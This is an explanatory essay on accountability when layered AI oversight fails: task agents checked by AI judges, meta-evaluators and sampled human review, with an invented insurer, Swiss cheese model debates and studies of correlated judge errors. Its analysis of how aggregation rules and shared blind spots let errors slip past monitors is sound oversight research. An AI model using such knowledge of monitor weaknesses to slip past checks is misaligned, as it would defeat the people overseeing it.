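# The problem of many hands in layered automated oversight of AI: who is responsible when every check fails

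## What is a layered oversight pipeline, and what is the problem of many hands?

A layered oversight pipeline is a sequence of checks that an AI agent's output passes through before it takes effect. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agent produces a decision or a piece of work, other AI models judge the result, a further model evaluates the judges, and people read a small sample of what is left. Organisations set up such pipelines largely because agents now produce more than staff can read. Intercom, a customer-service software company, says in *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026) that it lets AI approve some changes to its code because people have neither the time nor the mental capacity to properly review everything that AI now writes.

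When a harmful decision passes every check, each contributor can blame another. The people who read a sample of decisions never saw this one. The people who picked the judging models relied on good test results, and the managers who approved the system relied on the people who picked the models. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. They first identified it in the study of government.

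### The four roles and the people behind them

The task agent does the work, such as reading an insurance claim and the policy and deciding whether to pay. A judge is an AI model that reads the task agent's decision, usually with the documents behind it, and approves or flags it. If several judges read the same decision, someone has to decide how many flags are enough to stop it. A meta-evaluator is an AI model that assesses the judges' verdicts. It may only grade them, or it may be able to stop a decision itself. In sampled human review, people read a fraction of the outputs, picked at random or by a rule such as "every claim above a certain sum".

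Before the pipeline runs, people choose the models, write the instructions, set the number of flags and the sampling rate, and approve the system for use. They may never see a claim, but their choices determine which errors can get through.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, has described in unusual detail how its staff made such choices. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an AI model sorts proposed code changes into high and low risk, and low-risk changes go into the product without human review. The company's head of governance, risk and compliance helped draw up the risk framework. Staff decided that any change touching 100 or more files counts as high risk, regardless of how the model classifies it. They also agreed beforehand to end the experiment if engineers had to undo more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate.

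### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer's task agent decides 100,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them wrong, either by paying claims the policy does not cover or by refusing claims it does. Three judges read every decision. Each judge misses 20% of the wrong ones, and it takes two flags to stop a decision. A meta-evaluator then examines every decision the judges pass and misses 30% of the errors it sees. Finally, people read a random 1% of the remaining decisions before they go out. One month the agent refuses a claim that the policy covers, no layer stops the refusal, and the customer gets a refusal letter.

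| Role | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent | The claim, the policy and the customer's file | Nothing, once it has decided |
| Each judge | The decision and the same file, but not the other judges' verdicts | Nothing alone; two flags together stop a decision |
| Meta-evaluator | Every decision the judges pass, with their verdicts | Any of those decisions |
| Human reviewers | A random 1% of the decisions about to go out | Any decision in the sample, none outside it |

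The refused claim is one of roughly 62 wrong decisions that go out every month. This estimate assumes for now that the judges err independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The chance that all three miss a given wrong decision is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that exactly two miss it, leaving a single flag, is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 9.6%. Together the judges therefore pass 10.4% of the 2,000 wrong decisions, or 208. The meta-evaluator misses 30% of those, about 62. Even human reviewers who never made a mistake would catch only 1% of the 62, less than one a month on average.

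The reviewers read about 980 decisions a month. In slightly more than half of all months, that sample will contain no wrong decisions, so the insurer can learn very little from a clean sample.

Of every 13 wrong decisions that the judges pass, 12 carry one flag, which means that a judge caught the error but the two-flag rule let the decision through. If the insurer had acted on single flags, the judges would have passed 16 wrong decisions instead of 208, and about five would have gone out instead of 62. Acting on single flags would also have held up more correct decisions, taking more staff time and delaying customers with good claims, so the two-flag rule is not obviously careless. But the rule affects the outcome more than anything the human reviewers do, and the record of an individual claim does not mention the person who set it.

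### Pipelines in use

The best evidence that such arrangements exist comes from software, where the decision is whether to merge a change into a working product. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...*, reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 325 finished the questionnaire. About 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

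CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure is better evidence that the practice is common than of how common it is. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the codebase, although 58% said that they understand the intent of a change but not every detail. Some teams rely less on human review. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which people may review code but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing for one another.

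Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, describes one deployment in detail in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). When one of its engineers proposes a code change, up to seven AI reviewers examine it, each checking a different subject, such as security or performance. These reviewers correspond to the judges. A coordinator, running on a more capable model, does much of a meta-evaluator's work. It reads the reviewers' findings, merges duplicates, drops findings it considers false alarms, and approves or blocks the change. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes.

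Cloudflare's staff wrote the coordinator's rules to explicitly favour approval, so a change with one warning and nothing else wrong still goes through. An engineer can also override the whole system by typing "break glass", which happened 288 times in the month.

The invented insurer's meta-evaluator can only stop decisions that the judges have passed, so adding it can never let more errors out. Cloudflare's coordinator can also discard a reviewer's correct finding, so it can catch some errors but let through others that a reviewer had caught. Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings from its reviewers but gives no rate for what they missed. It says the system does not replace human review, at least with today's models.

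Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system in Australia that uses seven agents to process small claims for food spoiled in power cuts. One confirms that the policy covers the loss, one looks for fraud, and an audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for the person who decides whether to pay. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, whereas the invented insurer sends out refusals that nobody has read. Still, 49.7% of claims in Allianz's German pet insurance were fully automated in 2025. None of these companies describes all four roles working together in one system, so the invented insurer is to that extent a composite.

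### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem its name. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to any one policy in modern government, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In the version reprinted as *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) makes the stronger claim that working out which officials are morally responsible for a political outcome is "difficult even in principle".

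The words "even in principle" matter for pipelines because complete records of who did what might not settle who is responsible. An insurer could log every verdict and every change of threshold and know exactly how the refusal came about. It might still not know whom to hold responsible, because each contribution could look small and reasonable by itself.

Thompson argued that individuals are answerable for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual answers, that responsibility falls on whoever is at the top or on the group as a whole, and held that individuals are answerable more often than either suggests. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) later extended the problem from government to complex organisations in general and proposed designated overseers as part of the remedy.

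Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in 1996. She worried that as institutions handed consequential work to computers, fewer people would answer for the resulting harm. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument for machine learning. The barriers reinforce one another. A claims manager who tells a customer that "the model made an error" treats the error as a bug and blames the computer, without mentioning any of the people involved.

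The standard case from before AI is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the failings: software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability, and poor follow-up of accident reports. Each might have been harmless without the others. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

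When an organisation uses AI agents, the many hands also include people at other companies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, examine how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the company that develops a model, the company that builds a system on it and the company that uses the system. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what these companies know about one another's part. In the example, the developer of a judge model may know its typical errors without knowing that an insurer uses it to review refusals. The insurer, in turn, knows little about how the developer trained the model.

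Adding AI checkers also means that some of the hands are tools rather than people. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about the future of code review. One expected to have to review both the code and "the AI review of the code". Dorner and colleagues point out that tools that cannot bear responsibility then do part of the evaluation, while the developers remain formally accountable for work they have only partly evaluated.

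### Five senses of responsibility

Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says of the Australian system that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". That might mean that this person causes the outcome, deserves the blame for a bad one, must explain it, must pay for it, or has the job of preventing it. "Responsibility" can mean any of these, and in the case of the refused claim they do not all apply to the same person.

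*Causal contribution* is the weakest sense of responsibility. Someone contributes causally when an act or omission helps to bring about the outcome. Many people contributed to the refusal of the claim in this sense, including whoever chose the task agent's model, whoever required two flags, if one judge had raised a flag, and whoever set the sampling rate at 1% when a higher rate might have caught the letter. The models contributed too, but that alone has no moral implication, since a power cut can also be a cause. A reviewer whose sample happened not to include the claim made no difference to the outcome.

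*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame for a past act or omission. Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, held that it requires both causation and fault. If the manager who chose the two-flag rule had run a trial, seen how many errors the rule would let through, and judged the trade-off against delays to be reasonable, she would have contributed to the refusal, but it is far from clear that she would have been at fault. The case for blaming her is much stronger if she chose the rule to shorten a queue and never asked what it would let through, even though the customer gets the same letter in both cases.

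Someone can be *accountable* for an outcome without being to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable duty to explain and justify what happened, and the forum can question, judge and perhaps punish the actor. The forum for the refused claim might be the customer, a regulator or a court. Cooper and colleagues note that organisations and laws may designate people as accountable because of their rank or their ability to explain, whether or not they were directly responsible for the harm. For example, a head of claims who took up the post last week may have to answer for a threshold that her predecessor set.

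Practitioners do not agree on who this should be. In its survey, LeadDev asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. If each respondent gave one answer, more than a third named neither. Holding the requester accountable would hardly work in an insurer's pipeline, because the customer requests the decision.

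*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it can apply even when nobody deserves blame. If the policy covers the loss, the insurer owes the money, however carefully its staff built the pipeline. Paying the claim settles that debt but does not establish whether anybody acted badly. An insurer that looked no further after paying would learn nothing about the other 61 or so wrong decisions sent out in the same month.

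The remaining sense, *forward-looking responsibility*, is a duty, assigned beforehand, to see that something goes well. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* adopts a matching distinction from Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart, in which the problem of many hands is backward-looking when something has gone wrong and nobody can say who is responsible, and forward-looking when a good result needs several people to act. Intercom assigns forward-looking responsibility to the engineer who ships a change, who must watch it go live, monitor it and be ready to reverse it, even when an AI approved it. A claims pipeline has no equivalent engineer for each refusal. Unless the insurer has given a named person the job of finding out how many valid claims it refuses, the customer is likely to be the first to discover the error.

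## What does the Swiss cheese model say about failures that pass every layer, and what do its critics say?

The Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of how harm gets past several safeguards at once. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it between the late 1980s and 2000, and high-risk industries still use it. He wanted accident investigators to look past the last person in the chain to the people who designed and managed the system. The insurer's pipeline involves hardly anyone besides those people, so the model seems to fit the refused claim well. Its critics think it leaves out how the layers affect one another.

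### Reason's slices and holes

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, recount that he once spooned cat food into a teapot while a hungry cat howled, and that he later began recording his errors. In 1987 he and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched the first version of the model on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from the nuclear industry's idea of "defence in depth", in which several safeguards stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt.

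*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the famous version of the Swiss cheese model to doctors. Each defence, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, is a slice of cheese. Every slice has holes, and unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

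The holes have two origins. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse picking up the wrong syringe, and their effects are usually brief. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, lead people to make errors, while others, such as an alarm that staff have learned not to trust, weaken a defence directly.

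Reason writes that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". He had earlier called these conditions latent errors, and changed the term on Wreathall's advice because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. Calling the insurer's two-flag rule a latent condition therefore does not imply that the manager who chose it made a mistake.

Reason's case for focusing on latent conditions is mostly practical. People can find and repair them before anyone gets hurt, while the next slip is hard to foresee. Organisations also depend on staff to report mistakes, and staff will do so only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. Reason cites a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. He adds that managers have an interest in blaming individuals, because this separates the unsafe act from the institution's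 responsibility. He still accepts blame for some actions, and calls for a "just culture" in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy actions, but he does not say in the article where that line is.

### Do the layers act separately?

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, regards the model as a new version of the domino theory that the safety writer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich drew accidents as a row of falling dominoes, in which a person's background leads to a personal fault, then an unsafe act, and eventually an injury. Leveson objects that Reason, too, assumes independent barriers. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, calls the model "complex linear" because it combines latent conditions with unsafe acts, but its causes still run in one direction. In what he calls a systemic model, causes and effects act on one another.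 Sidney Dekker worries that, in practice, people who think in separate parts will perfect each part and neglect the whole.

Hopkins (2023) defends the model in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. He wrote for a volume in Reason's honour, so he is hardly neutral, but his reply to the domino comparison is convincing. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, the failure of one barrier is necessary, since the accident would not have happened without it, but it is not sufficient, because the next barrier will normally hold.

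Hopkins is less convincing on independence. He grants that barriers often depend on one another and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says that this "is not the fault of the model". That is fair to Reason, who never claimed that barriers must be independent. But the insurer's meta-evaluator sees the judges' verdicts before it decides, and drawing the pipeline as a row of slices would not prompt a manager to ask about that. If seeing two approvals raised the meta-evaluator's miss rate from 30% to 60%, twice as many wrong decisions would go out, even though the judges were no worse.

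Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attack only the 2000 diagram. A 1995 version used two-way arrows to show feedback between the organisation, the workplace and the defences. They also consider the model systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior decision-makers. But Reason soon abandoned the 1995 diagram, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no publication that has used it. It shows that he had thought about feedback, but it doesn't help people who know only the 2000 diagram.

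### Finding the holes

The Swiss cheese model does not specify what an investigator should look for, and several researchers have complained that Reason gave users no method for applying its slices and holes to a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze also describe a 2005 survey in which Thomas Perneger showed the picture to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Most knew that a slice stood for a barrier, but only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes, and half misread the arrow that runs through them.

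Reason answered his critics in a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, which he wrote with Jean Pariès and one of those critics, Hollnagel. He conceded that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze think its value lies in giving regulators, managers and front-line staff a picture they can discuss together. Perneger's survey makes this harder to believe, since people can discuss the same picture and mean different things by it. A better reply is that the missing tools now exist. Two of the critics, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, built a working classification of human error on Reason's ideas, and Reason helped develop Tripod, a Shell-funded method with a list of general failure types to check for.

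The complaint has less force for an automated pipeline than for a hospital. A hole in an AI judge is a type of claim that the judge wrongly approves, and the insurer can look for it by testing the judge on thousands of old claims for which the right answer is known. A hospital cannot test a tired surgeon this way. But testing the judges will not reveal a hole in the rule for combining their verdicts, because each judge may perform as well as expected.

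### When an extra layer does harm

Adding another slice to cover the holes in the others may not make a system safer. In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in complex systems because parts that all work correctly can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Each new safeguard adds more possible interactions. Sagan (2004) developed this theory in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* to explain why posting more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 might make the sites less secure.

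Scott Sagan describes three ways this can happen. An added component can fail in a way that disables all the others. Added people can put in less effort because they rely on one another. And an organisation that feels safer can start to take bigger risks.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages from Sagan, including his example of jet engines. He assumes that a plane can fly on one engine, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing, and that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. The 10% is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy. A plane with one engine then crashes 10% of the time, a plane with two crashes 8.2% of the time, and a plane with three crashes 11.5% of the time, because the risk that the third engine destroys the others outweighs its benefit as a spare. Sagan reports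 that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines.

The insurer's meta-evaluator can only stop decisions, so it has little in common with an engine that catches fire. Overconfidence is the greater danger. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. The second seal was a backup for the first. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. Nobody considered that the cold would affect both seals.

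An insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose it begins without a meta-evaluator and acts on any single flag, and about 16 wrong decisions go out each month. It then adds the meta-evaluator and, feeling safer, starts to require two flags so that fewer claims wait for staff. Despite the extra layer, about 62 wrong decisions now go out each month, nearly four times as many as before.

Sagan's argument drew several replies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards affect one another's performance, but shows that the result depends heavily on the numbers Sagan assumed. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current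 level, as Bunn proposes, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. He adds that a larger force can do things a small one cannot, such as never leaving anybody alone at a critical post. He wants facilities to collect data from mock attacks rather than argue from first principles.

In *How a System Backfires*, Navid Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Infiltrators among the guards, a type of failure that affects the whole force, could make extra hiring counterproductive. Slackening among guards wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation supports the logic of Sagan's argument but does not show how strong the effects are in practice.

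Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thinks Sagan exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguishes failures that cascade between components from failures with a common outside cause. In a pipeline, the two need different fixes. If the meta-evaluator approves a refusal because two judges approved it, the error has cascaded, and the insurer could hide the judges' verdicts from it. If all of them misread the same badly worded clause in the policy, hiding the verdicts won't help, and somebody should rewrite the clause.

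Bunn's advice is easier to follow in a claims department than at a nuclear plant. The insurer can run last year's claims through the pipeline with and without the new layer and count the errors. It must also account for any other changes its staff made because they had the new layer, or it will miss the effect Sagan feared most in the Challenger case.

### How far upstream to go

Almost anything can count as a latent condition. A two-flag rule, a sampling rate and a choice of models contributed to the refused claim, but so, perhaps, did a finance director who cut the claims staff, a lawyer who drafted an ambiguous clause and a regulator who allowed insurers to send refusals that nobody had read. If all of these people contributed a hole, listing them doesn't show whom to approach first, and Reason's model has made the problem of many hands worse.

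Young, Shorrock and colleagues warned in 2004 that rigid use of the model could turn an investigation into "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error. Reason had expressed some of the same worry in 1997, when he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place.

Hopkins replies that every accident has infinitely many necessary causes. A worker hurt on the job would not have been hurt if he had stayed at home, but nobody learns anything from this. Hopkins therefore wants investigators to concentrate on causes that somebody can control. This removes the trivial causes, but it leaves the finance director, the lawyer and the regulator on the list, since each of them controlled something.

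He also distinguishes using hindsight to prevent accidents from using it to allocate blame. Knowing how things turned out helps investigators prevent the next accident because they can see what people at the time could not, but it makes reasonable decisions look careless when investigators allocate blame. This is a good but limited defence of the model. The insurer can use Reason's categories to decide what to change and who should change it, which is a matter of forward-looking responsibility. To decide whether the manager who set the two-flag rule deserves blame, the insurer would need to know what she knew and what else she could have done, and the model covers neither.

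### The model in AI safety

AI developers have adopted the Swiss cheese image and defence in depth, the engineering practice behind it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a shift from seeking a single dependable technique to combining several imperfect ones. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Dung and Mai support the shift with a finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

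If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, they will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai therefore compare seven techniques for making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical and covers ways to build and train models, not ways to check the models' decisions. But it does show that people can use the Swiss cheese model without assuming that the layers fail independently.

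In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe the Swiss cheese model as an older conception that treats failure as random, and they want AI developers to learn from later safety science instead. In their view, which owes much to Leveson, safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. They criticise developers who add filters and "guard models" and treat the result as a safe system.

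The description is unfair to Reason, who traced lasting holes to managers' decisions. He would also have recognized many of the lessons that Kroll and colleagues draw from past disasters, including the harm done by constant rush and by bosses who do not want bad news. One of their AI cases is clearly what he called a latent condition. Developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care and used past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias.

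The two approaches differ more clearly over the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Reason gave it as an example of active failure, writing that the operators violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Kroll and colleagues write that the operators insisted they had followed procedures, and that investigators found no breach of procedure and no failed component. They blame interactions between parts of the reactor and an engineering culture that allowed people to run it in ways its designers had not intended. If they are right, an investigator who expects to find an unsafe act at the front line may see one that did not occur.

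### The refused claim, read both ways

Suppose one judge flagged the refusal and two approved it, which is how wrong decisions usually get past the judges.

| Fact | In Reason's terms | What an analysis of interactions adds |
|---|---|---|
| The task agent misapplied the policy | Active failure, if a model's output can count as an act | The judges read its decision before they reached their own |
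| Two judges approved the refusal | Active failures, with the same proviso | Their approvals cancelled the third judge's correct flag |
| The insurer required two flags | Latent condition | The rule worked exactly as its author intended |
| The meta-evaluator passed the refusal | Active failure, with the same proviso | It had already seen two approvals |
| People read only 1% of decisions | Latent condition | Managers may take a clean sample as proof that refusals are sound |
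| Nobody had the job of counting valid claims refused | Latent condition | Whoever set the two-flag rule never learned what it let through |

The proviso in the table matters for responsibility because Reason defined active failures as the acts of people, and no person did anything unsafe on the day of the refusal. The reviewers never saw the claim. If the insurer keeps to his definition, every human contribution to the refusal was a latent condition. Reason's model allows for this. He later wrote that unsafe acts at the front line are common but not essential, and Hopkins points out that neither of NASA's two lost shuttle crews did anything to cause its accident. If the insurer stretches the definition to include the models' errors, it will describe what happened more fully, but its list of active failures will include no one who could answer for them.

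An analysis of interactions starts from the fact that no component failed. The judges and the meta-evaluator missed no more errors than the insurer expected. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, so on her approach an investigator would ask what information reached the people who could have changed the settings. Hardly any reached them, because the reviewers' sample is often clean and a customer who gives up after a refusal does not complain. A manager who sees clean samples and few complaints might reasonably decide to sample even less.

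Reason's categories suggest changing the two-flag rule and the sampling rate, which the insurer could do immediately. The analysis of interactions instead suggests adding a monthly report showing the manager how many refusals flagged by only one judge turned out to be wrong. Without that report, she could tighten the rule this year and loosen it next year when the queue grows.

Kroll and colleagues argue that allowing people to raise concerns changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive. The same applies here, where the insurer had agreed beforehand not to treat them as decisive. One judge correctly flagged the refusal and the system logged the flag, but the letter still went out.

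## Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

The estimate that 62 wrong decisions a month get through the insurer's pipeline assumes that its models err independently. This is doubtful, because developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, and the insurer shows all of its models the same file. If the models' errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same items more often than chance would produce, several times as many wrong decisions can get through. The insurer would not detect this by testing each model alone, because each model's own error rate would be the same.

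### The same pipeline with a shared blind spot

Suppose that 10% of the 2,000 wrong decisions each month involve something that none of the four models can detect, such as an exclusion clause that they all misread. Those 200 decisions always get through. The insurer's tests still show that each judge misses 20% of all wrong decisions and the meta-evaluator 30%. Each judge must therefore miss one in nine of the other 1,800, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, and the meta-evaluator two in nine. About 3.4% of the 1,800 get past at least two judges, and the meta-evaluator misses two-ninths of those, or about 14. In total, about 214 wrong decisions go out each month.

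| Wrong decisions each month | Independent errors | Shared blind spot of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judges | 208 | 262 |
| Then stopped by the meta-evaluator | 146 | 48 |
| Sent out | 62 | 214 |
| Sent out without a flag from any judge | 5 | 201 |
| Expected in the 1% human sample | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The judges do only slightly worse than before. Most of the extra misses occur at the meta-evaluator, which still misses 30% of all wrong decisions but 82% of those that reach it, because most of those lie in the blind spot. Acting on single flags also helps much less. It would cut the total number of missed wrong decisions from 62 to about five if errors were independent, but only from 214 to 201 with the blind spot, because almost none of those 214 carry a flag.

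The human reviewers are the only layer that does not share the blind spot, and they see about two of the 214 errors each month. If they recognise every error they read, they will find none in about one month in nine. If the layers' mistakes were independent, they would find none in slightly more than half of all months. The sample therefore contains a warning, but only someone who knows how many errors to expect would notice it.

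### How many judges is a panel worth?

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel with correlated errors:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, with each judge scored 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right. The k judges are equivalent to k independent judges when r is 0, because their errors coincide only by chance, and to a single judge when r is 1, because they always err on the same items.

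In the blind-spot case, two judges both miss a wrong decision 11.1% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single judge's misses, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives an r of 0.44. The insurer's three judges are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this effective number above 1/r, which is 2.25.

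In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use the same blind-spot model, which engineers developed for backup equipment that fails from a common cause. They show that adding judges cannot bring the share of missed errors below the size of the blind spot. They also warn that the size of the blind spot cannot be determined from r alone, because judges' errors also coincide when some items are merely hard.

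Suppose that 36% of the wrong decisions are hard, that each judge independently misses five in nine of those, and that the judges catch all the others. Each judge still misses 20% overall, and r is still 0.44, but the judges now pass 420 wrong decisions under the two-flag rule instead of 262. If any single flag stops a decision, ten such judges would pass about two wrong decisions, whereas ten judges with the blind spot would pass 200. An insurer that knows only its effective number of judges cannot tell whether buying more would waste money.

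### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven developers a standard language task in which they judged whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

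Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, measured by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

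When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, so almost one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about one in 5,000 would have been wrong.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. If a blind spot had produced the whole correlation, all nine would have missed about 158. So the real panel had something like a blind spot, but much of the correlation must have come from items that were hard but not impossible. The 51 items make up about 16% of a typical judge's errors, whereas the blind spot assumed for the insurer makes up half. If the insurer's judges had a blind spot of the proportion Kohli found, and their errors were otherwise independent, a little over 100 wrong decisions would go out each month. The figure of 214 is an illustration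 and may be too high, but 62 is very probably too low.

Kohli's result held up well when the test was varied. Two other sets of 1,000 items gave effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48, and a task in which judges picked the better of two answers gave 1.99. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using judges from different developers did not help much either. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all of this kind.

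### Better judges, fewer independent ones

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones as well. They created their main panel of ten judges by giving five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, two different sets of instructions each. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

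Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56, which made them worth only 1.4 independent judges. On the same 400 pairs of answers, they were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the ten open-weight judges. An insurer choosing between the two panels should take the frontier judges, but it shouldn't expect much benefit from having three of them, since their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one of them alone.

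Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones and got an effective number of 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier judges. On a second dataset, on answer safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. They stress that the effective number describes how much the judges' average vote varies by chance and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

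A high effective number can be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias toward answers in a particular position on the page would often be wrong together. As they did this to more items, the majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation among votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The correlation was averaged over all pairs of judges, which hid the split between the group that failed and the group that did not.

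### Wrong answers or wrong labels?

All of these studies count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with a reference answer, but some reference answers are themselves wrong. Judges that get such an item right are all counted as wrong, so they appear to share a mistake. This matters most for accurate judges, because they make few real errors. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers in the frontier test were wrong and that each judge made real errors on 3.3% of the items, independently of the others. Each judge would appear to be right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between the judges' apparent errors, which are the figures Hossain and colleagues reported.

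There is no evidence that 5% of the answers were wrong, but the example makes the frontier result less secure. Hossain and colleagues did test the effect of bad labels by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which moved the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this test for the open-weight panel, whose judges are wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly matter. Kohli's finding is more secure, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

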